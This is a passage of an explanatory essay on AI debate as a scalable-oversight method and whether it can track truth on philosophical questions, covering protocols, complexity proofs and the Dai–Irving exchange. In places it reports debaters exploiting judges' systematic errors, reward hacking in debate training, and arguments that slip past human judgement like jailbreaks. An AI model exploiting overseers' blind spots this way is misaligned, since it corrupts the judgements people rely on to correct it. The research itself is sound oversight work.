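# Whether AI debate can track truth on questions with no verifiable answer

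## How AI debate works and which questions have no checkable answer

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model, who could not reliably answer the question alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them, a problem known as scalable oversight. A judge who would not have found the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once the opposing system points it out. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

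Most experiments on debate use questions with a ground truth, an answer that the experimenters know independently of the debate and can score the verdict against. Experimenters have no such answer for many questions on which people might want AI help, such as which moral theory is right or whether an AI system is conscious. Whether debate could still lead a judge towards the truth on these questions depends partly on how the procedure works and partly on what it means for an answer to be true in each case.

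### From question to verdict

Suppose a hospital board is deciding whether to move money from medical research to patient treatment. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, use a similar choice to illustrate decisions whose correctness depends on both empirical facts and values.

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. Alice says the board should move the money. Bob says it should stay in research. They then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the money would treat 400 more patients this year. Bob replies that the research money pays for a trial likely to save more people than that within a decade. Alice objects that another hospital is already running the same trial. Bob answers that the other trial excludes people over seventy, who make up most of this hospital's patients. The debate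 ends when one debater concedes because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind, or when they reach a fixed limit. The judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The transcript leaves out most of what bears on the question, including staff morale, the hospital's reputation and the wishes of donors. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, with a debate following a single path through it. They compare this to Go, where one game between strong players gives evidence about a position even though nobody has examined every continuation. For this to work, a debater must lose if it abandons its answer midway, and must be able to win by refuting just one of its opponent's points.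 The second rule fits the hospital case awkwardly, because the argument for either answer combines several considerations, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it.

A debater may also claim that the question has no confident answer. The judge should reward that claim only if the debater defends it successfully, since a system that could plead ignorance about everything would be useless. This option matters a great deal on value-laden questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly, but might miss an unjustified plea that the opponent failed to rebut.

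Debaters either take turns or write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Many experimenters use the simultaneous format because whoever speaks last has an advantage when debaters alternate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the simultaneous format, with three turns of at most 100 words per debater, because earlier evidence suggested that judges can lean towards the second speaker. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both formats and found no significant difference.

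### Who picks the sides

In the original proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either debater to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, giving one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees that the debaters disagree and directly tests whether honesty has an advantage. Other designs fall in between. In the "open debate" of Kenton and Siegel's team, one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway, and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the second debater more freedom. A proposer offers a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

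Neither arrangement fully suits the hospital board's question. If the debaters are assigned sides, nobody can say which one is defending the falsehood. If they choose their own sides, two copies of one model may both recommend keeping the money in research. The board would then hear no opposing argument and could not tell whether the copies agreed because the answer is right or because they share a bias from the same training.

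Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The board hears only from Alice, the consultant, and questions her. In their experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak opponent for debate, and they let theirs defend its own solution.

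The comparison also doesn't show why debate does better when it does. A judge in a debate hears a case for each answer and each side's replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer, with no replies. Any gain from debate over double consultancy comes from refutation. Ordinary use of AI provides only one case, so a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

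### Training a model or informing a decision

Debate has two different uses. In training, the verdict serves as a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model both write solutions to mathematics problems and argue against them as a critic, before a weaker judge model that stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as its author and 0.25 as the critic, and training adjusted the model to earn more in both roles. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The hospital board might receive a single recommendation, with no opposing case, from a system that had learned from thousands of earlier debates.

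When debate informs a decision, the people making it read the arguments themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants first recorded whether they thought a factual claim was true and how confident they were. They then followed three rounds of debate between two AIs, asked the debaters questions, and judged the claim again.

The distinction affects how much harm a bad judge does. A board that falls for a poor argument makes one bad decision, but if a judge with a systematic weakness supplies the rewards in training, the model will learn to exploit that weakness, which researchers call reward hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had made a system mostly honest. The argument assumes, among other things, that human input reliably rewards correct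 answers. It is restricted to conceptual and empirical questions in AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it would not cover the hospital board's question.

### What makes a question conceptual

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) roughly defines a question as conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Examples include whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) is the best moral theory, whether humans have free will, and whether the AI model GPT-5 is conscious.

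A question can be difficult without being conceptual. According to Cooper and colleagues, whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring numbers into primes and whether a given chemical can cause cancer are both non-conceptual questions. The answers may be unknown today, but mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and toxicologists broadly agree on what evidence would count.

A question also has to be one that arguments can make progress on to count as conceptual. Irving and colleagues mention a coin that someone has flipped and will never reveal. No one can check how it landed, but the question is not conceptual, because the debaters' arguments would give the judge no reason to favour heads over tails.

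Real questions are often only partly conceptual. Cooper and colleagues give the example of designing voting rules. Whether a set of requirements is consistent is a matter of logic, but which requirements a voting rule should meet is a conceptual question. The hospital question splits in a similar way. How many patients the money would treat is an empirical question, while how much a patient in twenty years should count compared with a patient today is a conceptual one. A debate could do well on the empirical part and badly on the conceptual part, and the judge would still give one verdict on the whole question.

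### What it means to track the truth

A procedure tracks the truth if its verdict would tend to change if a different answer were true. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the version that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, that a person knows something by a certain method only if, had it been false, the method would not have led them to believe it. The same condition can be applied to debate as a method. If the judge on the hospital board is so moved by patients in the wards that Alice would win whatever the facts, the verdict may be right, but it does not track the truth.

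Most epistemologists now reject this condition as part of a definition of knowledge. The main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, is that it has strange results. For example, it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. That objection has little force here because an overseer, the person or institution relying on the verdict, needs to know whether the procedure responds to the truth and doesn't have to decide whether the resulting belief counts as knowledge.

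A harder problem is that some truths could not have been otherwise. Seven could not have failed to be prime, and many philosophers think basic moral principles are equally fixed. If they are right, asking what the judge would have said had such a principle been false means asking about an impossible situation. In practice, we can instead take many questions, some whose true answer is "yes" and some whose true answer is "no", and check whether the verdicts vary with the answers. How to do this depends on why a given question has no checkable answer.

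**The answer exists but takes too much computation to find.** The board might ask how many patients the money could treat under the best possible timetable of staff, beds and operating theatres. This question has a definite answer, but there are far too many timetables to try them all. Irving and colleagues show how debate could handle a problem of this type, counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong half, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. A range with 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n halvings. Tracking truth is easiest to define for questions like this, and the mathematical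 proofs about debate concern problems with similarly well-defined answers.

**An answer may exist, but there is no agreed way to settle it.** For example, there may well be a fact about whether GPT-5 is conscious. For the hospital board, the corresponding question is whether preventing a death in twenty years matters as much as preventing one now, supposing that morality has an answer independent of what anyone thinks. Tracking the truth still means that verdicts vary with the facts. But the debaters can only narrow their disagreement to a premise that has no agreed check, such as that distance in time is morally irrelevant. The judge has to decide whether that premise is plausible, so the procedure tracks the truth only if the judge's sense of plausibility does.

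**There may be no fact beyond what careful deliberation would endorse.** Some philosophers think people construct moral truth by reasoning together. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it can still make sense to track such a truth, provided it is stable and does not depend on the procedure meant to track it. The right answer for the hospital might be the one the board members would reach after months of informed discussion. A one-hour debate could reach that answer or miss it. But if the right answer is whatever this debate produces, no verdict could be mistaken, so there is nothing to track. There is also nothing to track if careful deliberation would lead equally reasonable boards to different conclusions.

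Some philosophers abandon the idea of tracking truth altogether. According to Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, the American pragmatist John Dewey judged collective decisions by how satisfied people are with them on reflection, rather than by any fixed standard of correctness.

People often treat these three cases as one, but success at counting primes is little evidence of how well debate will work in the other two. It is also often unclear which case a moral question belongs to. Whether moral facts exist independently of deliberation is itself a conceptual question, so the board cannot look up the standard its debate should meet.

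### Weaker aims than truth

Debate might be worth having even if it fails to track the truth. A less ambitious aim is to track the merit of arguments, meaning how well they support their conclusions, regardless of how convincing a given judge finds them. For example, Bob's remark about patients over seventy is a good reply to the charge of duplication, whatever the board ought to do. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on the premise that judgements like this are less contentious than judgements about conclusions. A debate in which the better-supported case tends to win would track merit, but it could still mislead, because the best arguments found so far may favour a false answer.

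A more modest aim is to improve the judge's reasons. After the debate, the board knows about the other hospital's trial and whom it leaves out, even if Alice won through eloquence alone.

Whether debate must produce reliable verdicts or only better reasons depends on how it is used. Board members who will make up their own minds can benefit from better reasons even if they distrust the verdict. In training, the reward depends only on the verdict, so if the judge favors eloquent arguments, the model learns to be eloquent.

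### Why nobody can compute the judge's accuracy

Researchers usually measure debate by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answers, which they can calculate only for questions with an answer key. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy on questions about short stories they had not read.

The scoring rule in that experiment works only when the correct answer is known. The judge ended each debate by dividing 100% probability between the two answers, and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a member of the hospital board acts as judge, continues three times and finishes at 80% for keeping the money in research. The score is about −0.47 if that answer is correct and about −2.47 if it is wrong,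 because p is then only 0.2. Since the board's question has no checkable answer, nobody can determine which score the judge has earned.

The debaters can still be scored when a question has no checkable answer. Each receives the logarithm of the probability that the judge puts on its own answer, about −0.32 for Bob and −2.32 for Alice, regardless of which of them is right. A developer could therefore already train debaters on conceptual questions with well-defined rewards, but would have no way to tell whether the training was working.

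Without an answer key, researchers can still measure some effects of a debate, but not whether it made judges more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. If there had been no key, the same records would show only that some judges changed their minds. Researchers could compare judges' answers with the majority view of experts instead, but that would measure agreement with experts, which is a poor stand-in for truth on a subject like free will, where experts disagree.

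In their mathematics experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also trained a model without a critic. The judge's approval of its solutions kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to set rewards. Without those answers, the run would have looked to a developer like steady improvement.

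## The case that debate favours the truth

Optimists about debate base their case on its rules, which are the same whether or not a question has a verifiable answer. If those rules give honest debaters an advantage, debate should favour the truth even when nobody can check the answer.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a photograph that two debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Both can talk to the judge, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't accept this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a new lie that fits both the picture and his earlier lies, while Alice only has to describe what she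 sees. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found that the honest player usually won.

Two of the rules should add to the advantage. Because one exposed flaw is enough to win, a liar has to defend every statement, while the opponent needs to attack only the weakest. The debaters also choose their own sides, so Bob could have said "cat" as well. Irving and colleagues prefer this to rewarding one side for fooling the judge, because that would train a system to deceive. They hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

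"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. If the liar could change its claimed digit during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The experiment is a limited test of the central claim, because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them.

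### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program can solve the problems in the class P alone. If a single AI proposes a solution and the program checks it, they can settle the problems in a larger class, NP. For example, a hospital timetable that meets a hundred requirements may be very hard to find but easy to check.

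A judge can answer harder questions with two debaters than with one. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether at least one of its evacuation plans would work no matter what went wrong. The judge can check how one plan would work under one fault, but doesn't have time to check every combination of plan and faults.

| | Lift fails | Smoke fills the stairs | Power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | works | fails | works |
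| Plan B | works | works | works |
| Plan C | fails | works | works |

Alice says that such a plan exists and names one. Bob names a fault, and the judge checks that one square of the table. Alice can win by naming plan B, because no fault Bob can name defeats it. If plan B failed in a power cut, every plan would have a fatal fault and Bob could beat any plan Alice named. So if both play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when "yes" is the correct answer. The judge checks one square out of nine, and would still check only one if there were a million plans and a million faults.

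In symbols, the question is whether ∃x ∀y H(x, y), which reads "there is a plan x such that for every fault y, the judge H approves". A longer debate adds more turns to the chain. Similarly, a Go player has a winning position if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on to victory. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of this kind. The class includes the prime-counting problem, perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps.

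The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles that number.

These results assume that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Real debaters might produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offer protocols that deal with this for some problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may also be unable to learn a winning strategy through training, even if one exists. It constructs problems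 on which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

### What "true" means in the proof

The PSPACE result links the verdict to what the judge would conclude after filling in the whole table or, in a longer debate, after considering every possible argument and counterargument. That conclusion matches the world if the judge's elementary judgements are correct. In the prime-counting debate, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime, so the winning answer is a fact about primes.

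Suppose the judge wrongly believes that plan B fails in a power cut. Bob wins by naming the power cut, and the correct answer loses. The judge is right about the other eight squares, but Bob steers the debate to the ninth because that is his best move. If the judge checked squares at random, such a mistake would rarely matter, but it can decide every debate between strong players.

Irving and colleagues saw something similar in the digit experiment. When the pixels were random, the classifier's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates, the liar exploited a weakness in the classifier, succeeding mostly when it claimed an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspect that this weakness was an artefact of letting debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, since an honest debater could not point to a blank area where an 8 would have ink.

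In the model of Lechner and colleagues, each judge determines one set of correct answers, so replacing the judge can change which answers count as correct. They also prove that training by debate can magnify a judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each prediction, corrupting k labels adds about k mistakes to a good learner's total, plus a term that matters less as k grows. For debate, they construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. These worst cases don't show that typical debates behave this way.

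Irving and colleagues do not assume that people are good enough judges. People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may have no reply that works. Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits debate, but whether people reach that level is an empirical question. They concede that someone could reasonably trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions.

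### When simplified debates find the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose a way to measure how far a debate's outcome is from the truth. Their debate game selects a world w at random, and both debaters can see it. Each debater chooses an answer, they take turns arguing, and then the judge checks one fact. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome. A function τ measures how far each answer is from the truth in that world, with zero for a correct answer. A debate is "ε-truth promoting" if the outcome is never more than ε from the truth when both sides play optimally.

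The main results of "(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" concern a simplified version of debate called feature debate. It models the world as an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. If a drug would help 70% of patients and a debater answers 40%, that answer's deviation from the truth is 0.3. Each debater reveals N features. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about which worlds are likely and updates them correctly on each revealed feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

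A debate of N rounds reaches the true answer if that answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. Shorter debates can also work well if each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and the remaining error depends on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other when the debate ends. Kovařík and Carey also bound the error for questions on which later features matter less and less, in a variant where each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how sharply the answer can vary, so after 25 rounds it is at most L/32.

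But if the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. One cause is that the true answer may take longer to defend. A debater with ten turns cannot show that a drug is safe for each of eleven groups of patients, and the opponent only has to avoid helping. Another cause is that a single missing detail can reverse the answer. If the question is whether an even number of people voted yes in a secret ballot, a judge who knows all but one of the votes may be no closer to the answer than at the start. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, so the honest debater has to spend turns explaining it away.

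Kovařík and Carey derive a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answer. If changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from truth promoting. A small difference proves much less, because the order never matters when the evidence is independent, and the judge's final estimate can still be wrong in that case.

The model's negative results apply to conceptual questions more readily than its positive results do. A moral argument that needs eleven steps is as hard to defend in ten turns as a medical one. The positive results require a judge with accurate starting beliefs and a value of τ for each answer. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work. To assign τ for the hospital board's question, someone would have to specify how far each answer is from the truth, which is what the board is trying to find out.

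### What the safety case assumes

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The developer must defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
- At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

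The claim about equilibrium links debate to truth. Buhl and colleagues defend it using an imaginary process, M, which generates every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about each path. M is the completed table again, on a scale that nobody could compute. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, which a mathematical proof could establish, and that M's answers are mostly true, which is a hypothesis.

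Buhl and colleagues identify two ways in which debate could fail even with good judges. First, it could miss some true answers, because truths that people know only from experience with many examples may be hard to defend deductively. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to derive this from premises that a judge would accept. Buhl and colleagues worry more about the second way, in which a debater successfully defends a false claim, for instance by changing the meaning of a word between steps. A debater could argue that an AI system is conscious because it reports on its own states, and then that it deserves protection because conscious beings can suffer. A judge who sees only one step at a time might approve both. Conceptual questions seem especially vulnerable to this, since the meaning of a word like "conscious" is often part of the dispute.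 Cross-examination, which penalises debaters for inconsistent statements, could expose the switch, but the protocol behind the safety case does not include it.

The safety case also depends on what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input". Any random errors judges make should cancel out over many training debates, but systematic errors won't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. A developer would have to show that people's systematic errors are small and that the AI standing in for them reproduces their judgements faithfully. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's judgements with known answers, but reliability there may not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere, they can check that judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, but not that they avoid unknown ones.

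Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They make the task easier by excluding value judgements, which limits the system to questions on which they expect people to be less biased. Even so, they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

M might fail even if the human input is good, and nobody can run M to check. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted the safety case online, one commenter asked whether reasonable judgements about individual paths would add up to a reasonable answer across such an enormous tree.

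### When people disagree about the basic judgements

According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black-box oracle, which answers each question without revealing how it got there. This is a convenient way to model a judge checking whether a number is prime, but it is less clear what it means when sensible people would give different answers.

Suppose the hospital debaters agree on all the empirical facts. Spending the money on treatment would save 40 lives now, and spending it on research would save 60 lives in twenty years. A judge who counts all lives equally will side with research. A judge who discounts future lives by 3% a year will count the 60 lives as about 33 present ones and side with treatment. If either judge evaluated an exhaustive tree of arguments, they would reach the same verdict as in their debate. Both debates therefore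 meet the proof's standard, although they give opposite answers.

An optimist can reply that the debaters could go on to argue about the discount rate itself. At 3% a year, one death today counts for more than nineteen deaths a century from now, and a judge who finds this unacceptable may abandon the discount. The debate would then have settled a contested judgement by appealing to one that is easier to make. Much moral argument works this way, which is probably the best reason to think the case for debate extends to ethics. This method requires the easier judgements to be reliable, though, and another judge might accept the nineteen deaths and keep the discount.

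Contested judgements also arise in the technical work for which Buhl and colleagues designed their safety case. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the safety case, gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether its successor is secretly pursuing its own goals. Breaking a large question into parts can leave a judge with many decisions like this, on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true. They add that debate has no good way to combine uncertain evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on the same doubtful assumption, and a judge who treats them as independent will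 be far too confident.

Debates could be designed to tolerate some bad judgements. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives every such replacement.

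On the hospital question, Bob would replace the judge's answer about discounting. Alice could not establish that the board should fund treatment, and she would fail in the same way if she argued for research. The protocol would avoid a false verdict because it would not give the board a verdict.

It is also unclear how to choose ε. Skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions, which people get wrong far more often than everyday ones. When a reader asked how to estimate ε without correct answers, the post's author suggested comparing people's judgements with those of larger expert teams given more time. That would work only if extra time and expertise brought people closer to the truth, which is uncertain on a subject where experts have disagreed for centuries.

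Debate might still be useful when a premise is in dispute. A debater could argue that the board should fund research if it discounts future lives by less than about 2% a year, and treatment otherwise. Judges who disagree about discounting could all check the arithmetic behind the 2% threshold. This conditional answer could win under the rule that rewards a justified plea of ignorance, although the board would still have to choose a rate.

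Some optimists aim only for this kind of partial success. In the comments on the safety case, Irving compares imperfect philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but reliable across a wide range. Debaters might be able to show that a question falls outside the range where a theory is reliable, even if they couldn't teach the judge a better theory. In a discussion of *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) accepts that a powerful enough search for persuasive arguments would eventually defeat human judgement. He hopes debate will first let people evaluate more complex arguments than they can now, for long enough to find a better method.

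Another commenter on the safety case separates questions whose answers take a lot of computation from questions with no ground truth at all, and puts ethics and decision theory in the second group. On this view, people have to decide these questions through moral deliberation, which is a separate problem from getting debate to work. Optimists would then lose little by excluding value judgements. If there are moral facts, however, excluding value judgements leaves out questions that have true answers, and the optimists' argument applies to those questions only if people's elementary moral judgements are mostly correct.

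## The case that debate cannot be trusted on philosophical questions

When UK AISI posted the safety case by Buhl and colleagues in May 2025, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned its assumption that human judges give good answers. Irving, a co-inventor of debate who was then UK AISI's chief scientist, replied, and the two argued in the comments about how far debate could be trusted on philosophical questions. Dai thinks human philosophical judgement is too slow and too easily misled for debate to rely on. Irving shares many of these worries but expects debate to be useful anyway.

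### How a debate could leave familiar ground

Suppose a hospital board member is judging a debate about whether to keep money in research or use it to treat 400 patients now. Bob, who argues for research, says it might lead to a treatment that saves a trillion people over the next million years. Even if the chance is one in a billion, he says, that comes to a thousand lives on average, more than the 400 the board could treat now. The judge knows how to compare waiting lists but has probably never had to weigh a tiny chance of a vast benefit, so the judge's intuitions may be a poor guide.

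Machine-learning models often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, a problem called distributional shift. Dai worries that debate will create the same problem for human judges and for the AI that imitates them during training. A person faced with a new type of question may give a confused answer or need a very long time to think. A debater might also find an argument that bypasses the person's judgement, much as a jailbreak prompt gets round a chatbot's safeguards.

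The safety case partly addresses this by having the developer keep questions in deployment similar to those in training and continue training the system during deployment. Dai replies that debaters could lead judges to unfamiliar questions during training too. The rewards would then already be unreliable, and further training would not correct them.

### Why philosophy may be too slow

Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a post largely inspired by the original debate paper, suggests that the purpose of philosophy is to help people cope with unfamiliar questions. When a question confuses them, such as whether insects' interests matter morally, people can notice the confusion and reason about the question instead of applying old habits. Dai thinks this method may work on any kind of problem, but it is very slow. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of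 years without a final solution.

Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that may revise its answer as often as it likes. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but someone watching it can never tell whether the current answer is the last one. Similarly, a debate that ends after an hour gives only the answer reached so far, which might still change. In mathematics, a proof can end the argument, but Dai suggests that there may be no fixed number of rounds long enough to settle every philosophical problem.

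Irving's first reply is that people could formalise part of a subject by writing it as mathematics or code. They would check the formal version on questions they judge well, then rely on it where their judgement is weaker. The hospital board might test a formula for comparing treatments on familiar cases, then have a computer apply it to thousands of others.

Dai objects that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formula is right. A formula that adds up expected lives would give sensible answers about waiting lists but would also rank Bob's one-in-a-billion gamble as the right choice. He points to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for predicting data that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. In both cases, formal solutions looked good at first but proved flawed on closer examination.

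Another reply is that AI could help improve the checks before anyone depends on them. *Can we safely automate alignment research* accepts that having people think about conceptual research is a comparatively weak way to evaluate it. But it expects that AI systems doing experimental work, which is easier to evaluate, will help test and improve methods such as scalable oversight. This would help with Dai's problem only if methods that succeed on experimental questions also succeed on philosophical ones.

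### Whether people can undo their philosophical mistakes

Dai also worries that human philosophy is path dependent, meaning that the conclusions people reach depend on which arguments they happened to accept earlier. Once people have accepted a bad argument, he says, it is hard to talk them out of it. His example is Western philosophy's split into analytic and continental traditions. Even within the analytic tradition, philosophers confidently hold opposing views and rarely change their minds.

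These examples show that argument often fails to bring philosophers to agreement, but path dependence is only one possible explanation. The arguments may be evenly balanced, or the question may have no answer. The evidence for path dependence would be stronger if people who read the same arguments in different orders ended up with lastingly different views.

If Dai is right, path dependence undermines the idea that a debater can defeat a lie by exposing its flaw. Suppose Bob persuades the judge that only the expected number of lives saved matters. Alice objects that this principle could favor a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people over saving every patient now in the hospital. A judge who heard the objection first might have rejected the principle, but one who has already accepted it may accept this consequence too. Having both debaters write at the same time would stop Bob from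 speaking first, but he could still choose which of his own arguments to open with.

Giving judges more time may not solve this. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) rejects the idea that people's main problem is a lack of time to think, and argues that humans cannot safely oversee powerful AI. If someone's early mistakes shape how they judge later arguments, a month of reflection could leave them more confident in those mistakes.

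### What happens when AI searches for winning arguments

Despite all this, Dai hopes that humanity can make philosophical progress if left to itself. But he thinks the process is fragile and probably could not withstand much outside optimisation.

"Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose arguments, they evaluate arguments, and what they learn changes how they do both. Dai writes that it is tempting to train an AI to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Debate training resembles this plan, since an AI imitates the human judge and the debaters learn whatever arguments win. The search replaces the way people propose arguments, but the plan has no substitute for the way experience changes their reasoning. A doctor who has spent years with dying patients may see objections she would have missed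 as a student, and an AI trained only on her verdicts may not learn how she came to see them.

One commenter on that post suggested building several models of human philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with people reasoning under protected conditions. Dai answered that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had noticed and so would not know to test for.

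Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, describe a similar danger in technical research. They argue that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make different mistakes from humans, so reviewers will have less practice spotting them. Irving accepts that systematic bias in people could make even a complete examination of every argument unsafe, so the problem could arise before any debate protocol is applied. He hopes that a better protocol can compensate for some of that bias.

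### A debate that declines to answer

Irving's main proposal is that a debate should report uncertainty when it depends on questions too different from those people judge well. He describes how this might work in "Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight", the UK AISI post in which Bob can overrule a small fraction ε of the judge's answers.

The post treats the judge as a function H that gives an answer to each question x. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, which specifies how common each type of question is. Bob chooses a rule R, which equals 1 for the questions on which he will overrule the judge. The rule must satisfy

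Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

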